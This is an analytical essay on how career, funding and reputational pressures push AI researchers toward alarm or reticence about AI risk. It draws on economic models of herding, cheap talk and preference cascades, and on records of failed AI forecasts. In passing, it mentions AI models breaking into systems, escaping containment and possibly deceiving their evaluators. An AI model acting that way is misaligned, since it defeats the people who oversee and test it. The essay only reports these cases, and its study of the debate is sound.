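# Career, funding and reputational incentives toward alarm or reticence among AI researchers

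## What the pressures are and whom they act on

People who work on artificial intelligence disagree in public about how dangerous it is, and most of them have something to gain or lose by what they say. A researcher who gives a warning can gain press attention, grants and the respect of worried colleagues, but can also lose a job or a reputation for seriousness. Listeners who cannot follow the technical arguments therefore have to judge how much of a researcher's warning or reassurance reflects belief and how much reflects these incentives.

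The question of whether incentives shape what AI researchers say about risk reached millions of people in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Coxon accused the frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable AI systems) of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic research on alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, publicly agreed and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that many people took Hubinger's post for either a communications blunder or fear marketing, weeks before a share offering that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Both readings explain why Hubinger might have written the post, but they are not evidence about whether the chance is above 10 percent.

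Alarm here means a public statement, accurate or not, that puts AI risk higher or nearer than the speaker's audience does. Hubinger's figure was alarm to the wider public but nothing new among AI researchers, since the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton had already estimated 10 to 20 percent.

Reticence means saying less about a risk than one believes, by silence, hedging or a lowered estimate. The term comes from the climate scientist James Hansen, whose *Scientific reticence and sea level rise* (2007) describes a conference in the late 1980s. Participants told a journalist that most of them would say in a secret ballot that greenhouse warming had probably arrived, but they were reluctant to say so aloud. A secret ballot comes close to capturing a person's "private view", which here means what they would say about the risk if saying it had no consequences. Hansen suspected that money played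 a part, because the US Department of Energy had reversed a decision to fund his group after a 1981 paper on the effects of fossil fuels. But he admitted that he could not see how to prove that reticence existed, and it is harder to document than alarm because it mostly leaves no record.

A false alarm is a warning of harm that does not come, and false reassurance is a statement that a risk is small when it is not. Neither term implies bad faith, or even bad judgement. If the true chance of a disaster is one in ten, nine times in ten the person who said so will have raised a false alarm, and the person who called the danger negligible will seem to have been right.

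### Four groups of speakers

Universities pay academic machine-learning researchers, but much of the money for their projects comes from elsewhere. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) puts private investment in AI at about $93.5 billion in 2022, 18 times the 2013 level, and notes that many leading academics receive substantial support from technology companies. Academics also depend heavily on their colleagues' opinion of them, because hiring committees, tenure committees and peer reviewers can end a career.

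Staff at frontier labs receive salaries, and often stock, from the companies whose products they assess. Their employer can dismiss them, and their savings can shrink if the company's prospects worsen.

Safety nonprofits get most of their money from philanthropy. Much of it comes from donors close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to where it does the most good and counts AI catastrophe among its main concerns. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that AI Impacts, which surveys researchers about the future of AI, has taken money from Effective Altruism Funds. An organisation with only a few such donors may have to close if one of them stops giving.

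Government evaluators test AI models for public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Taxpayers fund their work, and ministers and senior officials set the budgets and can redirect the work or shut it down. The evaluators also need AI companies' cooperation to test a model before its release.

People move between these groups, so a person's current job title can be a poor guide to the rewards they have had or hope for. Paul Christiano, for example, led alignment work at OpenAI, later headed research at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and joined OpenAI's board in September 2026.

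### Why nobody can score p(doom)

Hubinger's 10 percent is what researchers call a p(doom), a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. People who give such numbers do not always mean the same event. Hubinger meant extinction within ten years, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25 percent chance of a looser outcome, that things go "really, really badly". Axios adds that 10 percent can be shorthand inside a lab for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, whereas people outside hear it as they would a 10 percent chance that a plane they were about to board would crash.

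Anyone can check a weather forecaster by counting how many of the days given a 10 percent chance of rain were wet. The philosopher Alvin Goldman described in *Experts* (2001) how such checks let laypeople trust specialists. Someone who could never calculate the date of an eclipse can still see whether it happens on the predicted day, and an astronomer who is repeatedly right earns trust about future eclipses. Forecasts of extinction can't be checked this way, because extinction can happen at most once and would leave nobody to compare the forecasts with the outcome.

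Success on short-term questions is weak evidence that a forecaster can predict long-term AI progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of attempts to predict AI that matches people across most tasks, points out that a forecaster may do well on short-term, well-specified questions, such as a test score by a given date, and badly on long-term, vague ones. It cites Armstrong and Sotala's analysis of 95 past predictions about AI timelines, in which experts' forecasts looked no different from non-experts'.

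*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that AI catastrophe has no comparable set of past cases and no settled theory from which to estimate its probability. Insurers, by contrast, estimate accident risk from past accidents, and astronomers estimate the risk from large asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts. A forecaster's general record would not expose a habit of inflating rare dangers either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two people who know the true probability of every event they forecast, except that one of them never gives a figure below 1 percent. If the two answer different sets of questions and a judge uses the Brier score (the squared gap between forecast and outcome), the better forecaster needs on the order of a trillion forecasts to have a 95 percent chance of scoring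 better. If they answer the same questions, the better forecaster needs roughly a hundred thousand, which is still far more than any person has on record.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not base policy on these probability estimates. Their reasoning also applies to low estimates, since no track record could confirm a figure of one in a million either. Outsiders can still examine the reasons behind an estimate and test some of the more immediate claims it rests on, such as whether today's models deceive the people who evaluate them. But they cannot test the estimate itself, which is why so much of the argument is about the people who give it.

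### Distortion and selection

Distortion occurs when incentives change what a person says. Selection occurs when incentives or beliefs determine who takes a job or answers a survey, so that a group's views lean one way although each member is sincere. For example, if a safety nonprofit advertises jobs, most applicants will already think AI could cause a catastrophe. Its staff will then give much higher estimates of the risk than the average computer scientist does, even if none of them exaggerates.

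Medicine has a well-documented case. Around 1980, cardiologists disagreed about whether drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats would prevent heart attacks. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard was cautious and judged the drugs by whether patients died. Joel Morganroth, among others, judged them by whether the irregular beats stopped, which took weeks to show instead of years. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) recounts how drug companies funded the quicker kind of study. Morganroth had favoured that method before he received the funding and continued to favour it afterwards. Funded researchers published more, wrote the textbooks and sat on advisory panels, and their measure became the field's default. Then a large randomised trial found that the drugs sharply raised the odds of dying. By one estimate, they had killed at least tens of thousands of people.

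Holman and Bruner showed in a simulation that funding can mislead a scientific community without biasing anyone's judgement. Each of twenty simulated scientists ran trials of whichever of two treatments looked better, saw the others' results, and updated by the rules of probability. On average the better treatment succeeded 50 percent of the time and the worse one 45 percent, but each scientist's method raised or lowered those rates, and some methods made the worse treatment look better. A company paid for extra trials by anyone whose method put the worse treatment's success rate above 48 percent. The extra data swayed colleagues, and newcomers copied the methods of established scientists, choosing whom to copy with a probability equal to that scientist's share of all the trials. Even modest funding made the community less likely to settle on the better treatment. When all the scientists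 started with the same method, the company had nobody to select and its money made no difference.

The simulated company knew every scientist's leanings in advance, which no real company does. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, removed that assumption and let the company learn by trial and error. The company could still pull the field away from the truth, although a second funder that gave out grants at random seemed to counteract it. They also cite reviews of clinical research in which sponsored studies favoured the sponsor more often than independent studies did, yet used methods that were at least as sound. Selecting which scientists to fund would produce that pattern, but so would subtler choices within a study, such as testing a new drug against a poor dose of its rival. All of this concerns drugs, where a trial eventually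 settled the matter.

In AI, selection probably runs in several directions. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a belief that AI can change the world draws people into the field, and that a high p(doom) may draw people into forecasting, though they add that this does not make any individual forecaster biased. The labs may also have attracted worried people. According to *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), the three leading companies each started with reducing large-scale AI risk as an important motive. But a person who thinks AI is likely to kill everyone has a good reason not to help build it, and a forecaster who grows worried may leave forecasting for safety work, which lowers the average p(doom) among those who stay.

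A gap between two groups' averages therefore cannot show that anyone is misrepresenting their views. Evidence of distortion has to come from comparing what the same people say in different circumstances, such as before and after they take a job, or on the record and in an anonymous survey. Even these comparisons will miss some distortion because, as Goldman notes, interests can make an expert's opinion less accurate while leaving it sincere. In that case, the expert's private view has shifted along with the public one.

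### Why a motive does not refute a claim

Each side in the AI debate points to incentives behind the other's position. The machine-learning researcher and entrepreneur Andrew Ng argued in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom* that fear attracts attention, impresses investors and helps large companies burden their competitors with regulation. Ng had also watched people start with mild warnings, receive praise, and grow more alarmist. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) adds that talk of extinction lets companies avoid harder questions about copyright and surveillance, and that well-meaning academics can serve corporate interests by joining in. On the other side, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) that people whose salary, stock options and prestige depend on unobstructed AI development will find it very hard to accept that their product may be unsafe.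 He reports that senior researchers, concerned about the field's funding, contacted colleagues who had published on deliberately malevolent AI.

Even if every item on both lists is true, the size of the risk is still an open question, because people can profit from saying things that are correct. Anyone who dismisses warnings because the speaker gains from them must also dismiss reassurance from people with stock options, which leaves no testimony to consider. In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Hall interviewed security specialists who saw recent break-ins by AI models as a faster version of a familiar problem, with better security practice as the most likely first answer. One of them works for a cybersecurity company, which gives him something of a motive but has no bearing on whether he is right.

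Among the accusers, Ng wrote that any particular person's motives are hard to guess and that arguments should stand on their merits, and Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, declined to judge whether sceptics had hidden motives. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy are less convincing when they answer the charge that safety research is a scheme for collecting money. They argue that even if the problem proved easy and every safety researcher lost their job, humanity would still be better off for having looked. That may be true, but it doesn't address the researchers' own interests, which the charge was about.

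Motives still matter when a listener has little else to go on. Goldman lists five things a layperson can use to choose between rival experts: their arguments, how many other experts agree, their credentials, their interests and their track record. For p(doom) there is no track record, and the arguments are partly technical. Agreement helps less than it seems to, because a second expert who would echo the first whether or not the claim were true adds no evidence. Interests are often the easiest of the five to find out, and they can be informative. In a 1999 study that Goldman cites, Friedberg and colleagues found unfavourable conclusions in 38 percent of cancer-drug studies with nonprofit sponsors and in 5 percent of those with company sponsors. The gap is a reason to read company-sponsored studies with care, though either distortion or selection could have produced it.

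Probability gives the right size of the discount. A warning is evidence of danger to the extent that the speaker would be likelier to give it if the danger were real than if it were not:

P(warning | high risk) ÷ P(warning | low risk)

If someone would warn nine times in ten when the risk is high and three times in ten when it is low, their warning triples the listener's odds that the risk is high. If applause or a grant would lead them to warn nine times in ten whether the risk is high or low, their warning is not evidence of either danger or safety. Listeners should judge reassurance from someone who would lose money by warning in the same way, by how much more likely that person is to give it when the risk is low than when it is high.

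The table sets out the main pressures. "Doomer", in the eighth row, is a usually disparaging label for someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is likely.

| Pressure | Pushes toward | Acts mainly on |
|---|---|---|
| Attention from press and public | Alarm | Nonprofit staff, well-known academics, lab staff |
| Respect from worried peers | Alarm | Nonprofit staff, safety researchers in labs |
| Grants from donors concerned about catastrophe | Alarm | Nonprofit staff, some academics |
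| Commercial value of seeming powerful, and of rules that burden rivals | Alarm | Lab leaders and their staff |
| Salary, stock and the threat of dismissal | Reticence | Lab staff |
| Confidentiality rules and contracts | Reticence | Lab staff, present and former |
| Company money for university research | Reticence | Academics |
| Stigma of the "doomer" label | Reticence | Academics |
| Political control of budgets and mandates | Either, depending on the government | Government evaluators |
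| Rarity of any penalty for wrong reassurance | Reticence | All four groups |

Several of these pressures can act on one person at once. For example, an alignment researcher at a frontier lab may own stock that would lose value in a public scare, but also have colleagues who think less of anyone who plays down the danger.

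## A simple model of when a researcher speaks

Suppose a researcher believes that a danger is real with probability p and must choose between warning the public and saying nothing. Four quantities describe how the choice affects them personally. F is the penalty for a false alarm, such as the credibility they lose if they warn of a harm that never comes. M is the penalty for false reassurance, which they face if the harm comes and they had not warned of it. (Silence counts as reassurance here, although people may forgive a researcher who kept quiet more readily than one who said there was no danger.) Whether or not the harm comes, a warning brings an immediate reward a, such as attention or a grant, and an immediate sanction s, such as a reprimand or dismissal.

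A researcher who warns gets a, pays s, and also pays F if the danger is not real, which has probability 1 − p. Warning is therefore worth a − s − (1 − p)F on average, while silence is worth −pM. Warning is worth more than silence when

p > (F + s − a) ÷ (F + M)

The right-hand side is the researcher's threshold, the probability of danger above which a warning is worth more than silence. In an invented example, a researcher loses 4 units for a false alarm and 1 for false reassurance, with no immediate reward or sanction for warning, so the threshold is 4 ÷ 5, or 0.8. A researcher who puts the probability of danger at 0.7 will say nothing, despite thinking it more likely than not. If warning brings a reward of 3, the threshold falls to 1 ÷ 5, or 0.2, and the same researcher will speak up with no change in belief. If warning instead brings a sanction of 1, the threshold rises to 5 ÷ 5, or 1,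 and a warning is worth no more than silence even to a researcher who is certain of the danger.

The same formula gives a threshold for the public. If missing a real danger harms the public 99 times as much as a false alarm, the public is better off hearing of any danger more likely than 1 ÷ (1 + 99), or 0.01. The 99 is also invented, and someone who thinks precautions are expensive might prefer 9, which gives a threshold of 0.1. With either figure, even the researcher who gets a reward of 3 units for warning keeps quiet about some dangers the public would want to know about. A reward of 3.95 would lower the researcher's threshold to 0.01. But a reward above 4 would push it below zero, and the researcher would then warn of everything, including dangers they did not believe in.

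F and M only matter if somebody eventually finds out who was right. After an extinction, nobody would be left to impose M. With M at zero and no immediate reward or sanction, the threshold is F ÷ F, or 1. A warning that names no date may never be proved false, which makes F zero too. The researcher then warns whenever a is greater than s, regardless of p. Statements of p(doom) may come close to this case, since nobody can score them.

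Researchers still count penalties that are years away, but give them less weight than this week's praise or reprimand. If the researcher in the example values F and M at half their size, a reward of 1 lowers the threshold from 0.8 to 0.4 instead of to 0.6.

### What a listener can infer

A listener who knows a researcher's threshold can estimate the researcher's belief, p, from whether the researcher gives a warning or stays silent. Suppose the listener initially considers every value of p from 0 to 1 equally likely, so the average is 0.5. The table shows how far a warning or silence should move that average.

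| Incentives | Threshold | Average p after a warning | Average p after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| F = 4, M = 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| The same, with a reward of 3 for warning | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| The same, with a sanction of 1 and no reward | 1 | No warning comes | 0.5 |
| The public's costs, 1 and 99 | 0.01 | 0.505 | 0.005 |

When someone has a lot to lose by warning, their warning is strong evidence of what they believe and their silence is weak evidence. When someone would gain by warning, their silence is the stronger evidence. If a lab employee would lose their job for speaking, their silence should not change a listener's estimate of p at all. A listener who wrongly thinks the employee would enjoy the attention will take the same silence as a sign that p is about 0.1.

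If a researcher puts the danger at 0.3 and warns about it because doing so could bring in a grant, the incentive has distorted the decision to speak, but the researcher may still be sincere about the danger.

Instead of saying "danger" or nothing, researchers could state p itself, which would tell the listener far more than any warning in the table. Economists have studied why experts often fail to do this even when nobody pays or threatens them. Their explanation starts with what listeners conclude about the expert, which is also the source of much of F and M.

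### Experts who want to look able

The classic model, from *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990), shows that investment managers who care about their reputations may copy each other's decisions and ignore their own information. Two managers decide one after the other whether to invest. Each is either smart or dumb, and neither knows which. Each gets a private signal about whether the investment will succeed, which is informative if the manager is smart and noise if the manager is dumb. Both care only about how able employers think they are, and employers judge this from the two decisions and the investment's outcome.

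The key assumption is that smart managers tend to make the same mistakes, while dumb managers' errors are unrelated. Moreno de Barreda (2011), in a lecture on the model titled *Reputational Herding*, says that smart managers observe "a piece of the same truth". When two managers disagree, employers therefore suspect that both are less able than they had thought. The second manager avoids this by following the first, even when their own information points the other way. If the investment fails, the two share the blame. Copying is sensible for the second manager but wasteful for everyone else, because nobody else learns what the second manager knew.

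Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that herding does not need this assumption. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that people think an AI system is 60 percent likely to be safe, and that each expert's evidence points the right way 70 percent of the time. The first expert finds evidence of safety and says so, which raises the probability to 78 percent. The second finds evidence of danger, which brings it back to 60 percent. "Safe" is still the better bet, so an expert who wants to be proved right says "safe". A third expert knows that the second would have said "safe" either way, and so faces the same choice. Listeners therefore learn only what the first expert found, no matter how many others follow. Goldman warned about a second expert who would echo the first whatever the truth, and his warning applies here even though none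 of these experts is lazy or dishonest about the bet they are making. If the first opinions had leaned towards danger, the experts would have herded towards alarm.

*Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) models a single expert with nobody to copy. The expert receives private evidence about the state of the world, and abler experts receive better evidence. The expert then sends a message that carries no direct penalty or reward ("cheap talk"). An evaluator later learns the truth, compares it with the message, and revises their opinion of the expert's ability. The expert cares only about that opinion. Ottaviani and Sørensen proved that, outside special cases, an expert whose evidence can vary continuously will not fully reveal it, even though the evaluator checks the message.

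Suppose the audience thinks a danger is 10 percent likely to be real, and an expert has evidence, of a kind that is right 70 percent of the time, that it is. The expert should now put the chance at about 21 percent. But there is still a 79 percent chance that the danger is not real, in which case an expert known to have seen signs of it will look less able. So the expert reports no sign of danger. Saying "21 percent" would not help, because the evaluator could deduce the evidence from the number. Under these assumptions, a listener learns nothing from the expert whenever the audience's starting estimate is below 30 percent or above 70 percent. At the public's threshold of 0.01, the difference between 10 and 21 percent could greatly affect how much the public should spend on precautions.

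An expert who is estimating a quantity is tempted to shade the estimate towards what the audience already expects. If the audience expects AI to reach some milestone in 2040 and the expert's evidence points to 2030, the expert is tempted to say it points to a later year, because an extreme forecast looks poorly informed. Listeners who understand this will discount what they hear. In one version of the model, the expert can then credibly say only whether the evidence points to an earlier or later date than the audience expected. Listeners who discount the forecast learn less than the expert knows but, unlike those who take it at face value, they are not misled on average.

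The same wish to seem competent can also lead experts to exaggerate. If experts know how good they are, the best ones tend to hold more extreme beliefs, because they have more reason to trust their own evidence over the general opinion. A listener who expects honest forecasts will then take a bold one as a sign of ability, which tempts experts to make forecasts more extreme than their beliefs. A researcher eager to seem competent might therefore shade a p(doom) either towards the audience's estimate or away from it, and a listener can't tell which from the motive alone. In the model, competition between experts does not restore honesty as long as their evidence is independent and they value reputation in the standard way.

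All of these experts face an evaluator who eventually sees the outcome. Ottaviani and Sørensen point out that experts who all want to look able can convey information because the evaluator can compare their messages with the outcome. For extinction there is no outcome to see, so an expert who cared only about looking able could convey nothing about p(doom) unless listeners could check something else, such as the expert's forecasts of nearer events.

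### Advisers who want to look unbiased

Listeners also ask whether an expert has an agenda. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, gives the example of a Cold War analyst who favoured better relations with Cuba but did not want to seem soft on communism. In Morris's model, an adviser may be unbiased, wanting exactly what the decision maker wants, or biased, always pushing in the same direction. The adviser has evidence that is usually right, gives advice, and later advises the same person on another decision. The unbiased adviser has no career to protect and cares about their reputation only because they want the decision maker to listen next time.

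Suppose a minister thinks there is an even chance that an adviser on AI is biased and would warn of danger whatever the evidence. The adviser's evidence is right three times in four, and an unbiased adviser reports it honestly. By Morris's formulas, if the adviser warns and the danger proves real, the minister's confidence that the adviser is unbiased falls from 50 percent to 43 percent. If the danger proves unreal, it falls to 20 percent. If the adviser says there is no danger, it rises to 100 percent, since a biased adviser would have warned. A warning lowers the adviser's standing even when it is correct, so this part of the loss belongs in s in the threshold formula.

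Morris proved that if later decisions matter enough to the adviser, the minister learns nothing from their advice on the first one, about either the danger or the adviser, even if the adviser is honest and wants to help. An honest adviser who has seen evidence of danger is tempted to deny it so as to be believed later. The more often honest advisers do this, the more suspicious a warning looks, until biased advisers also gain nothing by giving one. Morris took the idea from the economist Glenn Loury, who argued that when a community shuns people for voicing a view, the people who keep voicing it are mostly those who care little what the community thinks of them, so listeners have some reason to suspect the next person who voices it.

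An honest adviser avoids the message that the listener would take as a sign of bias. If politicians suspect safety researchers of always wanting more regulation, those researchers have a reason to play down bad news. If worried safety researchers suspect lab staff of always defending their employer, a lab employee has a reason to hold back good news. In AI, listeners often suspect both biases. Morris notes that when only two messages are possible, suspicion of both biases leaves advisers room to be honest, because neither message marks them as biased. With a wider range of messages, advisers would cluster in the middle.

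Morris's result is weaker when the adviser can prove what they saw, for example by sharing a test that others can repeat. It is also weaker when the adviser values honesty for its own sake, or when the present decision matters more than later ones. A researcher who thinks the next AI model could be catastrophic has little reason to save their credibility for the one after. Concern for reputation also has benefits, since it sometimes restrains biased advisers and helps the decision maker identify them.

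### Hidden views and sudden cascades

The penalty for a false alarm also depends on how many others raised it. A researcher who raises one alone takes all the blame, while one of fifty who raise it together takes little. If sharing the blame cuts F from 4 to 1 in the earlier example, the threshold for speaking falls from 0.8 to 0.5. Researchers with the same private view may therefore all stay silent or all speak, depending on what they think the others will do.

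The economist Timur Kuran built a theory of revolutions on this. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) used the term "preference falsification" for publicly stating a preference that differs from your private one. Kuran defined your private preference as the position you would take in a secret ballot. The climate scientists at Hansen's conference fit the description. Kuran wrote about support for governments, whereas a p(doom) is a belief, but someone deciding whether to reveal a belief faces much the same trade-off.

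In Kuran's model, each person publicly backs either the government or the opposition, based on reputation and integrity. The reputational benefits of backing a side grow with the number of supporters it already has, while people's integrity makes it uncomfortable to say something they don't believe. People ignore their effect on the outcome because one person in a large population changes almost nothing. Those who most want change will therefore join the opposition while it is small, and others will wait until it is larger.

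One of Kuran's examples has two stable outcomes, in which either nobody or everybody backs the opposition. If people expect it to have less than 20 percent support, its support shrinks to nothing, but if they expect more, each new supporter brings in others until everyone has switched. Before the switch, everyone appears loyal, just as they would in a country where nobody wants change. Kuran argued that this is why the Iranian revolution surprised almost everyone. A CIA study found the Shah's position very secure 16 months before he fell, and Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, privately doubted in the spring of 1978 that it would succeed. In *Now out of Never* (1991), Kuran gave the same explanation for the collapse of communist governments in Eastern Europe, where citizens had misled even themselves about the chances of an uprising.

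The sociologist Mark Granovetter had already shown how such a run of people, now often called a preference cascade, can depend on a single person. In a version with ten researchers, all ten have the same worry and differ only in how many others must speak before they will. One needs nobody, one needs one other person, one needs two, and so on up to nine. The researcher who needs nobody speaks first, followed by the one who needs one other person, then the one who needs two, until all ten have spoken. If the researcher who needed one other person needs two instead, the first researcher still speaks, but nobody follows, because everybody else is waiting for at least two people.

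Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) gives the original example, in which 100 people are on the edge of a riot. Granovetter compared two almost identical crowds, one in which all 100 people joined in and one in which only one did. He imagined newspapers blaming a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second. By the same reasoning, if one researcher gives a warning and nine colleagues stay silent, their silence does not show that they disagree.

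*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) gives the general condition for a cascade to reach everyone. At every stage, the number of people who have already acted must be enough to make a larger number willing to act. Ten researchers who each need one other person to speak first will all stay silent because none of them will go first, even though they are on average much more willing to speak than the ten who all spoke.

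The outcome is less fragile if people are a little unpredictable. Macy and Evtushenko let members of a simulated crowd sometimes act before reaching their threshold, or fail to act after passing it. At the lower of the two main levels of randomness, someone with a threshold of 2 percent of the crowd had about a 45 percent chance of acting when only 1 percent had acted. The size of a cascade depended much less on who was in the crowd, and some crowds began to act without a natural instigator. The effect was stronger in larger groups, so in a small research team one reluctant person may still change the outcome.

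People who join late in a cascade may not share the view they voice. In Kuran's account, people with little private wish for change join the bandwagon because by then supporting the old side would do them more harm than good. A cascade of warnings could likewise reveal hidden worry at first and later lead doubters to hide their doubts. The statements that AI company insiders made in September 2026 may have been a cascade, but separate reactions to the same events would have looked much the same.

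### Conscience, loyalty and self-deception

The threshold formula omits conscience, but Kuran's integrity term shows how to add it. If keeping quiet about the danger would trouble the researcher by an amount c, the threshold becomes (F + s − a − c) ÷ (F + M). With F at 4, M at 1, a sanction of 1 and no reward, setting c at 2 lowers the threshold from 1 to 0.6. Conscience can also keep a researcher quiet. Someone who puts the probability of danger at 0.3 and would be applauded for raising the alarm may decline because the audience would assume the researcher was more certain than that.

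Loyalty can act like a sanction, since publicly criticizing friends and colleagues is painful even if nobody punishes it. But a loyal employee may also take a concern to a manager instead of a journalist. The formula counts this as silence, although an internal warning could reduce the danger more than a public one. Researchers can also be loyal to worried colleagues, and may then find it just as hard to say that a risk has shrunk as others do to say that one has grown.

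Self-deception is harder to add, because the formula holds p fixed while the incentives change. Kuran likewise takes private preferences as given. But people can talk themselves out of a belief when acting on it would hurt them. Suppose a researcher has a threshold of 0.8 and believes 0.85. They ought to speak, but dread it. If they find reasons over the following months to lower their estimate to 0.75, they can stay silent without hiding their view, and they would give the same 0.75 in a secret ballot. Praise can raise an estimate in the same way. The people Ng watched grow more alarmist as others applauded them may have come to believe what they were saying.

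## Who pays for a wrong warning and for a wrong reassurance

Some people who worry about AI argue that researchers risk nothing personally by reassuring the public. In the threshold formula, M, the penalty for false reassurance, would then be close to zero while F, the penalty for a false alarm, would not, and many worried researchers would stay quiet.

One argument for the claim is that reassurance is the default and people rarely record it. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks prominent predictions about AI and had graded five by August 2026. The one hit was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four misses were that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90 percent of code, become smarter than any human, and join the workforce, each by a date that has now passed. All five are predictions that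 AI will do something. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) lists one failed prediction from each of 23 people, made between 1950 and 2025, and all but one of the 23 expected AI to arrive too soon. If someone predicts that AI will do something by 2025 and it doesn't, the failure is visible at the end of that year, whereas saying that AI is "nowhere near" doing it sets no date for checking.

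The people missing from these lists do exist. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would not solve a famous open mathematical problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. If the solution holds up, the median estimate was wrong by about 28 years, but no single researcher can be held responsible for it, and they share the blame as Scharfstein and Stein's investment managers did.

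The last argument, that nobody would be left to blame anyone, applies only to extinction. If an attack using AI killed thousands of people, the survivors would want to know who had called the danger remote. A researcher who expects smaller disasters to come first therefore has some reason to fear being wrong.

Critics have attacked AI sceptics without waiting for a disaster to prove them wrong. A columnist in the Oman Observer accused "hardened" sceptics of giving people "a false sense of security". There is therefore some reputational penalty for reassurance, at least for people who reassure the public loudly.

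### Warnings without dates

The main reply is that warnings can be just as hard to refute. If someone says that AI will kill everyone but gives no date, no number of years without a catastrophe can prove them wrong.

Some people who give such warnings defend not giving a date. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, distinguishes easy predictions from hard ones, using the example of the physicist Leo Szilard, who correctly foresaw nuclear chain reactions but could not have said exactly when the technology would arrive. The page also shows how much forecasts have changed. In 2021, forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus expected the first "truly general AI" in 2049. A year later they expected it in 2037, and a year after that, in 2033.

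This is a fair defence of the warning's content, since people can know that a bridge is unsafe without knowing which lorry will bring it down. It doesn't help a listener decide whether to trust the person giving the warning. F is close to zero for that person, just as M is close to zero for the sceptic who says "nowhere near".

Sceptics can also delay being held to account for a wrong reassurance. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago, when people worried about AI taking over the world, many computer scientists replied that there would be plenty of warning signs first. AI agents would break out of containment, for example, or solve major mathematical problems, and that would be the time to panic. Aaronson, a computer scientist, believes the signs have now appeared. He complains of a "shell game" in which sceptics respond to each new feat by saying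 that nobody ever doubted it, then name something else that AI has yet to do.

People who put dates on their predictions are the most exposed to a penalty, whichever side they are on. At present, most of these dates come from people who expect a lot from AI, which is one reason so many of the predictions on lists of failed forecasts are theirs.

### What happened to people who were wrong

In each case below, a named person publicly predicted what AI would or would not do, the prediction proved wrong, and someone published the comparison. The cases are illustrative rather than representative, because critics mostly check the predictions of famous people. They also concern what AI can do rather than whether it will cause a catastrophe, although denying that AI will be able to do something often serves to reassure people.

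These conditions exclude OpenAI's 2019 decision to hold back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse. OpenAI had warned only that people might misuse the model, not that they certainly would. Many researchers mocked the decision as hype, and when OpenAI released the full model nine months later, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger grades this as a miss. Hinton won a Nobel Prize in 2024, and journalists still report his estimate of the chance of extinction. The mistake would have harmed a medical student who gave up radiology on his advice far more than it harmed him.

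On the sceptical side, the technology columnist Ed Zitron has repeatedly predicted that AI will stop improving. Luu's *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* checks his forecasts. In November 2024 Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said big technology firms were forcing AI into their products because they no longer knew how to grow. Meta's revenue rose by 22 percent in 2025 and by 30 percent in the first half of 2026. The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot* reports that Zitron's newsletter has 80,000 subscribers and that The Atlantic and The Guardian have published his work. Luu needed more than 1,000 words to answer one small part of one talk, which helps explain why so few people do this kind of checking.

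In a narrower case, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, predicted in July 2025 that AI would progress rapidly in mathematics, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Todd counts Schmidt among the few people who got this right. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, with the help of Anthropic's Claude. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing". Marcus stressed how much Alpöge had guided the work and pointed out his own correct prediction in 2024 that methods based on formal checking would help mathematics more than other fields. The post does not mention his remark about Schmidt's forecast.

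None of the published checks mentions any of these people losing a job or an audience because of the error. The same seems to be true outside AI. Luu compares Zitron with the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who wrote in 1968 that India could not possibly feed 200 million more people by 1980. In 1971 Ehrlich said he would take even money that England would not exist in 2000. He published another book of warnings in 1990, and in 2015 he said his language would now be "even more apocalyptic". Critics attacked his record for decades, but he kept his platform. The people at greatest risk from his mistake were in India, since he had endorsed a proposal to stop sending food aid to countries considered hopeless.

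These cases suggest that F and M are both small for famous people. But they probably make the penalties look smaller than they are, because anyone who lost their standing after a bad forecast is no longer prominent enough for critics to check. Famous people can also survive mistakes that a doctoral student could not, because a student has no Nobel Prize or large newsletter to fall back on after a false alarm or a false reassurance.

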